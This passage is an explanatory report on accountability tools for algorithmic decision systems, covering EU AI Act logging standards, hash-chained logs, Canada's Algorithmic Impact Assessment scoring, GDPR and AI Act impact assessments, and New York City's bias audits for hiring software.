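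Two draft standards would give providers more detailed instructions. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, describes how to design logging for an AI system. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it, links it to Article 12 and is meant to become a harmonised standard.

The international draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes log entries that can include a time stamp, the source of the entry, the type of event, the data and a severity level. The data can include input features and output values, and an employee's decision to override the system is one of the event types. The format can therefore hold nearly every field in the welfare example, but the provider chooses which events to log according to risk. The provider must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. It must also specify how the system reacts to failures such as a full log memory.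 Otherwise, a system could overwrite records of old decisions without anyone noticing.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists what a log must capture under the draft. Most of the items concern errors, such as error codes, failed operations and recovery steps, and will help an engineer repair the software. But when a welfare model flags an honest claimant, there is usually no error code, because the software has worked as its designers intended.

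CEN's European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, somewhat clarifies what "appropriate to the intended purpose" means. The provider has to determine the level of traceability and answer set questions about the harm the system could cause. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so a provider might have to plan to keep logs for more than six months if wrongly stopped benefits could lead to a family's eviction.

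Under the draft's definition of traceability, the logs must also allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The definition leaves out the affected person, whose access to their own records depends mainly on the GDPR. It also doesn't require enough detail to reconstruct the whole decision. An authority could confirm that version 1.3 was correctly scoring benefit claims on 9 May without learning why E17 sent this claim for investigation.

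Neither standard was final in June 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that the international text had reached the final draft stage and the European one the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed both as under development in July. CEN plans to publish the European draft on 30 May 2027 and its version of the international standard two weeks later, about six months before the duties begin. A standard on quality management became applicable as a harmonised standard earlier, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

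CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure for AI standards that lets them skip the final formal vote if the enquiry is positive, in which case they will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. This saves time but may limit outside influence on the text. For example, if a claimants' group persuaded its national body to ask for a field recording the employee's reasons, the first edition could still appear without it.

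### What organisations record in practice

Most organisations that use algorithmic systems probably already keep some kind of log, though often for reasons unrelated to the people those systems affect. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed practitioners through the online recruitment platform Prolific. They started from 400 people with software development experience and invited those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems, until 100 had responded. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience. Their systems were used for purposes from hiring to purchasing and logistics, so not all made decisions about individuals.

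Most respondents (87%) said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, such as customer data, usage and performance measures. In 47% of the organisations, people also kept some records by hand, most often about the system's design and updates. The most common purpose of record-keeping was to monitor or improve performance (74%), followed by checking that the system worked and finding faults (65%). Only 31% mentioned legal or regulatory compliance. These priorities resemble VDE's list of error details, and records kept for these purposes may lack the inputs and reasons that a claimant's lawyer would ask for.

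Only 15% of respondents agreed that their organisation was failing to record something it should or would like to record. But only 11% had received queries or challenges from outside about their records, so most had little chance to find out whether the records would hold up in a dispute. In 16% of cases, the organisation itself had found faults in its records, such as missing details or inconsistencies.

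In the survey, 16% said that their organisation had to record information that it would prefer not to, for example because of a law or contract. Some worried that leaked records would help competitors, and one worried that the organisation could be fined if anyone gained access to the data. The people who write rules about records rarely implement them, so a software team may build something different from what a regulator expects.

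Twenty-three respondents said that employees had tried to evade or resist record-keeping. One described colleagues who made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and reversed them after the audit. An auditor who saw only the data on the day of the visit would have found nothing wrong. Other respondents reported better habits, such as more careful documentation. Of the 58 who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the change positive.

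Some of the resistance is understandable, because the records also expose staff to surveillance. In the survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisations used them to monitor or improve staff performance, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". In the welfare example, the entry that identifies E17 lets a court check whether a qualified person looked at the claim, but it also lets a manager count how many claims E17 handles in an hour. If rejecting a label requires a written justification and confirming it requires one click, E17 may start confirming more labels. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations could adopt policies to restrict the use of such records for monitoring workers.

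The percentages are rough because the sample was small and each respondent described their own workplace without anyone checking the records. These figures cannot show how common evasion is among welfare offices or employers, but the account of the reversed changes shows that an organisation can have extensive records and still mislead an auditor.

### Detecting later changes

A tamper-evident log lets people detect changes to old entries. It relies on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 64-character code, and changing a single digit in the record gives a very different one. SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find a second record with the same code.

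In a hash chain, the software joins each new record to the previous hash and calculates a new hash from the two:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, joined to record *n*)

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. For example, a toy hash function starts from 0, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new score in hundredths, and keeps the last two digits. In this example, the office scores three claims, and an employee later changes the first score from 0.58 to 0.54, so that it falls below the threshold.

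| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 58 | 54 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 37 | 09 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 33 | 37 |

If the employee changes only the score, it no longer matches the stored hash of 58. But someone with full access to the log could recalculate all three hashes and produce a consistent chain that ends in 37. To expose this, the office has to give the latest hash regularly to someone outside, such as a regulator. A regulator who holds 33 can then tell that a chain ending in 37 has been altered. Haber and Stornetta proposed linking time stamps with hashes in 1991, and the company they founded later printed a hash every week in the *New York Times*. Anyone who alters a new entry before the office sends out the next hash can still escape detection.

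The chain cannot prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If E17 typed that a bank statement was missing when it was in the file, the chain preserves the false reason. It also cannot prove that the log is complete. Deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain, but the chain stays intact if the software never wrote an entry for a claim. To find such gaps, an auditor has to compare the log with an independent count. If the post room registered 212 applications on a day when the log has 209 entries, three are unaccounted for.

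A chained log of every edit would have revealed the changes that employees reversed after the audit, because it would have recorded both the change and its reversal. It would not stop employees from entering flattering figures. Organisations also have to add this protection themselves. Solozobov notes that even software with fixed rules does not produce hash chains or sequence numbers on its own, and the international draft standard leaves each organisation to identify the integrity protection it needs.

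Deleting personal data when the retention period ends would normally also break the chain. One solution is to store the claimant's data separately and put in the chain only a hash of the data combined with a random value, so that nobody can guess the data by trying likely entries. The office can then delete the data and the random value without breaking the chain, but nobody can check the deleted content afterwards.

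### Recording the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argued in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that organisations should record the whole process around a decision as well as the model. They called this reviewability, and based it on how courts review decisions by public authorities. A court may ask whether the authority had the power to act, followed a fair procedure and considered the relevant facts, and it would learn little of this from an account of how 15 features produced a score of 0.58.

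They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and later investigation, with records at each stage. For Amsterdam, this would mean recording why the city wanted the software, where its training data came from, how staff handled each claim, and what audits or complaints revealed. Suppose claimants from one district object that the model flags them too often. The logs of their claims will show high scores, but only the training data records can show whether the cause was closer scrutiny of that district in the past.

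Recording every stage costs money, and Chappidi and colleagues warn that organisations may collect too much as a precaution, contrary to the data protection rule that they should hold only what they need. Cobbe and Singh also worked on that survey, so it is partly a study of the side effects of their own proposal. The framework calls only for information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the forum that will use it. These criteria are again matters of degree, but an organisation can at least work through them stage by stage before a dispute begins.

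In one British case, missing records limited what anyone could prove. South Wales Police used cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this in court. One question was whether the police had met their legal duty to consider possible discrimination. A police witness had examined the sex and ethnicity of the people who triggered alerts, but the system had deleted everyone else's images almost immediately, so he did not know who else had walked past the cameras.

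Without that information, it is hard to judge bias from the number of alerts. For example, if 2,000 women and 6,000 men passed the cameras and the software wrongly flagged 30 of each, it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the women and 0.5% of the men. The manufacturer also refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details of the software's training data, so an expert for Bridges could not say whether this system was biased.

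The Court of Appeal ruled against the police on this point in 2020 because they had never satisfied themselves that the software did not discriminate. They could not delegate this duty, and the manufacturer's secrecy did not excuse them from it. The court did not find that the software discriminated, and Bridges could not have proved bias on the same evidence if he had needed to.

Chappidi and colleagues cite the case as an example of a privacy measure that hindered a fairness check. The AI Act's minimum for remote biometric identification would hinder such checks in the same way, because it requires the log to hold input data only for searches that led to a match. But storing the face of everyone who walks down a street would be a serious intrusion. Testers can measure bias less intrusively by running the software on volunteers whose sex and ethnicity they know, as Britain's National Physical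 Laboratory did for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police in a study published in 2023.

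## Impact assessments before and during use

In an impact assessment, the deployer must forecast a system's harms before there are any logs to examine. The Canadian federal government's assessments are among the best documented because departments must publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into use. The Directive took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It does not bind companies or provinces.

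### How the Canadian score works

The assessment is an online questionnaire in which answers carry points. In the current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions measure risk and 41 measure mitigation, or what the department does to manage that risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
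| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and ecosystems | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Safeguards for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to the raw impact score. A system that scores up to 25% of the maximum is at Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

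Suppose a federal department wants to score benefit claims for likely error, as Amsterdam did, and its answers come to 90 risk points. That is 53% of 169, so the system is at Level III. The department then counts its mitigation points. If it has at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 of the 77 points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%

The system is now at Level II. With 61 mitigation points there would be no deduction, and it would stay at Level III.

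The deduction is all or nothing, so a department with 61 mitigation points gets no more credit than one with none. It changes a system's level only when the risk score is near a boundary, so a system with 110 risk points is at Level III with or without it. A department can reach the 62 points needed for the deduction without any points for consultation, because the points for the other safeguards total 67.

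Questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about impact. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision, and zero in the other areas, would have 60 points, or 36%, and be at Level II. No real system would score zero everywhere else, but severe effects on people are not enough by themselves to produce a high level. The Directive nevertheless describes the levels by severity, with Level IV for decisions whose effects are often "irreversible and perpetual".

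The Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. On mitigation questions, this gives them the least credit for safeguards they cannot confirm, but on risk questions it also gives unknown risks the lowest score. If the department in the example did not know the answers behind 6 of its 90 points, its score could fall to 84, just under 50%, and the system would be at Level II without any deduction. A department can therefore end up with fewer duties because it knows less about its system. Assigning the highest score to unknown risks would give it a reason to find the answers.

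### What a lower level changes

The table shows the main duties at each level in the 2023 version of the Directive. A deputy head is the most senior official in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice that the department uses the system | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
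| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

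The 62nd mitigation point could remove the requirement for a human decision by lowering the benefits department's system from Level III to Level II. At Level III, an official had to decide every claim, staff had to take courses and the deputy head had to approve the launch. At Level II, the software could refuse a claim on its own, but the department still had to consult an expert, tell claimants about the system and explain each refusal.

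A government may reasonably want to reward a department that tests its data and offers an appeal, because these steps make the system safer. But a claimant could reasonably object that good privacy protection does not replace having a person read the file.

The government amended the Directive again on 24 June 2025. A November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, extended notice and basic training to Level I and required a senior official to approve systems at Levels I and II. It kept the boundary for human decisions between Levels II and III. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper that adapts a US risk management framework to Canadian rules.

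### Peer review, publication and updating

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the answers partly describe plans, and again just before launch, to check that the result fits the system they built. They publish the later version on the government's open data portal in English and French.

From Level II upwards, outside experts also examine the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for this. Reviewers can be academics, officials from other parts of government, researchers from civil society groups or paid consultants, normally with at least five years' relevant experience. They begin by checking the department's answers against its documents to confirm the level. If the answers are wrong, the reviewers should not continue until the department has dealt with the discrepancies.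 They then review areas such as data quality, fairness and security, and report major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch.

Peer review provides a check on self-assessment, but it has some gaps. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. It can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason, and the government encourages but does not require it to publish its response. More importantly, Level I systems need no peer review, so a reviewer may notice if a department wrongly scores a system at Level II instead of III, but will not see the answers if the department wrongly scores it at Level I.

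The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before launch. It must review and update its assessment on a schedule it sets itself, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV, or those that affect many people, but gives no maximum interval. A model can become less accurate without any change to its functions, for example because the people applying for benefits have changed. In that case, only the schedule would prompt a new assessment.

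### What the government's own reviews found

*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (2022) was fairly critical. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who wrote it as policy staff at the Secretariat and not on behalf of the government, counted only five assessments published since 2019. They attributed this partly to the exclusion of older systems and to the pandemic, but thought many institutions might also have been unaware of the Directive.

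Departments had published some assessments only after launch, which the rules allowed at the time. They did not have to publish peer reviews, and no rule specified when a review should take place. They had to test their data for bias but not the model. They also had to give people a "meaningful explanation", but the Directive did not define the term, so one department could send a detailed account and another a few general sentences. The Directive also excluded the government's internal services, so it did not protect a federal job applicant rejected by software.

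Bitar and colleagues also reported that the Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action under the Directive. The measures available to it ranged from extra training for officials to financial penalties. Only five assessments had been published, so it may have known of few breaches.

The government fixed several of these faults in April 2023. It required departments to publish assessments and peer reviews before launch, extended the scope and added tests of the model. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) focused on whether departments were complying. It proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the requirements. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where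 staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct faults.

The same review proposed no longer requiring the release of source code for government-owned systems, on the ground that no other federal source code had to be released. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the June 2025 amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing and monitoring.

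### What the published assessments contain

The World Privacy Forum (2024), a US research group, reported that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024. Nearly half came from the immigration department. The first federal AI register lists 409 systems, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). The two numbers are hard to compare because the register came later and includes systems outside the Directive's scope.

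It is hard to tell how often departments update their assessments. In the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, the record for an assessment of automated passport processing dates from April 2024 and was last modified in June 2025. The record for a veterans' mental health benefit dates from December 2022 and was modified in November 2024. These dates do not show whether a department reconsidered the risks or only corrected a keyword. To find out, an outsider would have to compare saved copies of the files.

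One published assessment covers a machine learning system for managing the workload of the employment insurance programme. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show 30 risk points, 29 mitigation points and no deduction, which made it a Level I system. The department therefore did not have to obtain a peer review or notify claimants. That may well be right for software that only organises work, but the public can judge this only from the department's own answers.

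*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines a more consequential case, the software Canada's immigration department uses to sort temporary visa applications by risk level. It compares the department's assessment and the peer review by Canada's National Research Council with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, procedural safeguards and limited impacts. The applicants could not see how the department had reached its decisions, so they compared cases and tried to work out the criteria.

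Das and colleagues also found that the assessment did not adequately address the effects of waiting. The Canadian questionnaire covers how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed, but someone waiting for a visa can lose a job or miss a family event before getting a decision. An assessment made up largely of fixed questions may overlook harms that its writers did not foresee.

This evidence concerns what the assessment leaves out, not whether the department answered the questions correctly. People who post on Reddit are not a random sample of applicants, and those with delayed or refused applications probably post more. Applicants also cannot easily tell whether a delay came from the software, a staff shortage or a missing document.

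Published assessments are useful to some readers. Kaye (2025), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, mentions an immigration lawyer who consults them to understand the systems that affect his clients. A lawyer who knows that software sorted an application by risk can ask for the relevant records, but a client without a lawyer is much less likely to find the assessment.

### The two European assessments

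European law has two similar duties. The first, in Article 35 of the GDPR, requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. An assessment is always required for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people affected.

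If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the controller's measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice, and can prohibit the processing. But the controller itself judges how much risk remains, and if it concludes that its measures are sufficient, it does not have to send the assessment to anyone.

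Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. Like the other high-risk duties, it will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do the assessment for most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list. The duty also covers banks that use AI to score people's creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life or health insurance. It does not cover a private employer that ranks job applicants with AI, although that employer will usually have to do an assessment under the GDPR.

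The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if such harm occurs, including how people can complain. It can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, or rely on one from the provider. This saves work, but a provider in another country may know little about the claimants in a particular city.

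| | Canada's Directive | GDPR, Article 35 | AI Act, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A federal department introduces a system that makes or supports administrative decisions | Processing likely to create a high risk | First use of certain high-risk systems, mainly by public bodies and providers of public services |
| Author | Department | Controller, with advice from its data protection officer if it has one | Deployer |
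| Content | Scored answers about risks and mitigation | Processing, necessity, proportionality, risks and safeguards | Use, people affected, risks, human oversight and plans for harm and complaints |
| Recipient | The public, and peer reviewers from Level II | Data protection authority if a high risk remains | Market surveillance authority |
| Publication | Final version in full | Not required | Summary in an EU database for public authorities, with exceptions for fields such as policing |
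| Update | On a schedule and after changes | At least when the risk changes | When the deployer considers the information out of date |
| After a bad result | More duties, and Treasury Board approval at Level IV | Consultation with an authority that can prohibit the processing | Notification, but no approval or automatic ban |

None of the three forbids a deployer to use a system just because the assessment went badly. The GDPR comes closest, since the controller must involve an authority that has the power to stop the use. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results but need not wait for a reply. The Act as adopted in 2024 also sets no EU-wide fine for deployers who breach Article 27, so the penalties depend on national law.

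A court can still examine an assessment later. In the South Wales Police case, the Court of Appeal also found fault with the police's data protection impact assessment for their cameras, made under a British rule similar to Article 35. The police had not properly dealt with the risk of leaving officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The court ruled in 2020, after the police had been using the cameras for about three years.

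The Netherlands has tried a less formal method, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which researchers at Utrecht University developed for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. Lawyers, programmers, managers and the staff who will use the system discuss a series of questions and write down their answers, without assigning points or levels. The questions cover why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and methods it uses, and how staff will act on the output. The group then identifies any fundamental right that the system restricts and discusses whether the restriction is justified. The group can consider harms that a fixed questionnaire omits, but the results are harder to compare between organisations.

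Dutch public bodies tested the method in pilots. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reported on the pilots and recommended better coordination, especially where several municipalities use the same algorithm. It also noted a strong need for ways to exchange experience and recommended clarifying how the method relates to the AI Act's assessment and other required checks. From December 2027, a city that introduces a new welfare model could have to complete both the AI Act and GDPR assessments while also using the Dutch method. The AI Act lets a deployer build on its GDPR assessment, but someone still has to work out which questions overlap.

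### Does self-assessment change anything?

Critics object that deployers assess themselves and that the results have no consequences. The first objection has considerable support. The Canadian department answers the questions, chooses the reviewers and can see in advance how many points it needs. It also makes the initial decision about whether a system needs an assessment at all. Since 2018, Canadian immigration officers have used a tool called Chinook that condenses visa files into simplified views. According to Das and colleagues, the department maintains that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. These features alone would not exempt a tool from the Directive, which covers any technology that assists an official's judgement.

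The results of an impact assessment can have consequences. In Canada, the impact level determines whether a person must make the final decision and who approves the system. Under the GDPR, an organisation that finds high remaining risk must consult the regulator. Both rules give organisations a reason to understate risk, because a department that reports more risk takes on more duties and a company that does so may have to delay its launch. The AI Act partly avoids this problem because deployers must notify the authority whether or not they find serious risks.

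Defenders reply that the main benefit comes earlier, when a team changes a design after considering the questions. The Canadian scoring gives teams some reason to do this, because data questions carry nearly a third of the risk points. A team near a boundary could reach a lower level by leaving out sensitive information it does not need. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*, which draws on work with Britain's NHS AI Lab, describes assessments as useful for putting principles into practice.

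There is little evidence that this happens. Canadian officials say assessments are better when people from several disciplines complete them, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, but these officials promote the tool. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 students complete assessments of imagined generative AI systems and found preliminary signs that the exercise changed how the students saw the risks. The students had no ministerial deadline or supplier contract, so the result is weak evidence of what a department would do.

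Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, ask how organisations respond to the evidence an assessment produces. They worked on an assessment with residents of San José, California, where the city was testing computer vision. A front-page newspaper article revealed the pilot while it was under way. Residents can contribute knowledge that officials lack, but the city still decides what to do with it.

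An assessment is more likely to get a response if it is tied to something the deployer or provider needs. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's design for the NHS, a company that wanted access to a national collection of medical images would have to complete an assessment and discuss it with patients and members of the public. A committee would then judge whether the assessment was good enough and take it into account when deciding whether to release the data.

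In Canada, the government could test the defenders' claim with documents that departments already have to produce. Each department completes the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, but publishes only the later version. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether a team lowered its score by removing a risky data source or only by changing its answers. Departments could publish both versions with a short explanation of the differences. They could also publish the first version for projects they then abandoned. Researchers could then count how often an assessment led to a design change, and peer reviewers could check whether the change was real.

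## Bias audits that compare outcomes between groups

Unlike an impact assessment, a bias audit requires an outsider to compare how the system has treated different groups, such as men and women. New York City has required these audits for hiring software since July 2023 and was the first jurisdiction in the world to require them for commercial systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Employers must publish the results, so researchers have been able to study the audits and count the employers that posted none.

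### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) lets an employer or employment agency use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Software that only picks whom to interview also needs an audit, even if a manager makes the final choice.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, wrote rules that define the tools more precisely. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. A computer must also have helped set the tool's inputs and their weights. The law would therefore not cover the age limit that iTutorGroup allegedly programmed into its software. An audit would not have revealed the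 limit anyway, because the required comparisons cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the provider, or have a financial interest in either. The provider can still be closely involved. In one example in the rules, an employer asks the provider for an audit, and the provider gives the auditor data it has collected from several employers.

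Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's rates and ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool, and keep this information online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

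The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must disclose that the employer will use such a tool, list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, and explain how to request an alternative selection process. A general notice on the careers page is enough, so an applicant can easily miss it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the option to request an alternative as a right to "opt out". But the rules do not oblige the employer to offer one, so an applicant who objects to the software may have no option but to apply elsewhere.

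A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500, with each day of unlawful use counting as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, at $1,500 a day. They add that the law is unclear on whether violations accumulate per system, per applicant or per job posting.

No audit result breaches Local Law 144, so an employer whose tool selected no women could publish an impact ratio of zero and keep using the tool. Discrimination law, which the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces, would still apply.

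### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

The selection rate is the share of a group's members whom the tool advances. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), give the example of a job for which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance:

men: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5, and 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1

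women: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4, and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

The women's ratio is 0.80, exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978. If 39 of them had advanced, the ratio would be 0.78, which would suggest a problem under the rule. It is only a rule of thumb, so discrimination may be present or absent on either side of the threshold.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks suitable people. Software that chose applicants at random would be useless for hiring but would have ratios close to 1. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the test for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows is a former chair of the EEOC, the agency that sued iTutorGroup, and warns that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection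 against practices with unequal effects. If the administration succeeds, a low ratio will probably matter less to federal enforcers. The impact ratio is also just one of several fairness measures that can conflict with each other.

Auditors must calculate the ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can show differences that are hidden in the broader categories. In an example in the city's rules, women have an impact ratio of 0.979 overall, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.789. But only 17 Native American women applied, and the tool selected 7 of them. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90, so a low ratio in a small group may be due to chance. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if the summary includes the reason and the group's numbers.

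Many tools produce a score and let the employer set the score an applicant needs to advance. For these tools, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of a group's members who score above the median of the whole sample. Using the median makes results easier to compare, but few employers interview half of their applicants, so the scoring rate may not reflect the differences between groups at the cutoff an employer actually uses.

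Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.92. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 14 men and 6 women. At that threshold, the women's ratio is 0.43. The employer would have to publish the 0.92 but not the 0.43.

### When an applicant's group is unknown

Auditors can calculate a rate only for applicants whose sex or race they know. Under the city's rules, they exclude everyone else and report how many people they excluded. If that number is large, the published ratio may be far from the true one.

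Suppose a tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, and the most selected group has a selection rate of 0.5. Another 50 applicants have not stated their group. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far the ratio of the first group's rate to the most selected group's rate could move by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to the first group, and that the tool selected either none or all of them.

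| Assumption | Selected | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known applicants only | 40 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All 50 belong to the group, none selected | 40 | 150 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| All 50 belong to the group, all selected | 90 | 150 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

If the tool selected *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and there are *x* unknown applicants, the group's selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). A ratio of 1.2 means that this group would be the most selected one, so by the city's definition its ratio would be 1 and the other group's would fall to 0.83.

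The range of possible true ratios is wider for smaller groups. One example in the city's rules leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. The reported ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, based on 390 people, but the true ratio could be between 0.51 and 1.27. For the 41 Native American applicants, the reported ratio is 0.85, but the true ratio could be between 0.12 and 1.78, which makes the reported figure almost meaningless.

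These are extreme cases, and Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that applicants with missing demographic data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they did, 70% of the impact ratios in the audits studied could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. They doubt that assumption too, because research suggests that people who withhold demographic information differ from those who give it.

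An auditor can narrow this range, because the employer knows how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 in the example, and the top group's rate stays at 0.5, the ratio must lie between 0.62 and 1. The range could widen again if some of the 50 belong to the top group, because its rate would then change. The city does not require auditors to report how many unknown applicants the tool selected.

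### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit that employers, providers and auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Finding the reports and extracting their data took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because the department had no public collection of audits and employers posted them in different places and formats. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which removed the earlier results.

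Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that nearly all the ratios in a smaller set of reports were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a full audit contains 23 ratios, so even a small share of low ratios can be spread over half of the audits. With so many comparisons, one low ratio is weak evidence against a tool, particularly if it concerns a small group.

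In 83% of the audits, information on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than had supplied it. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it, and in 62% they could not find the job concerned.

Some auditors did not calculate the ratio as the city defines it. The most selected group has a ratio of 1, so no group should have a higher one, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these were audits by DCI Consulting Group of tools made by HireVue, a provider of hiring software. Because of how DCI combined data, it sometimes compared groups with one that was not the most selected, which can make a ratio too high. For example, if the most selected group has a selection rate of 0.5 and another has a rate of 0.36, the correct ratio is 0.72,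 but using a comparison group with a rate of 0.4 gives a ratio of 0.9.

Three quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants, but the data often came from other employers as well as the one that posted the report. Employers may rely on an audit of pooled data if they contribute their own data or have never used the tool. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide a problem at one employer.

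| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

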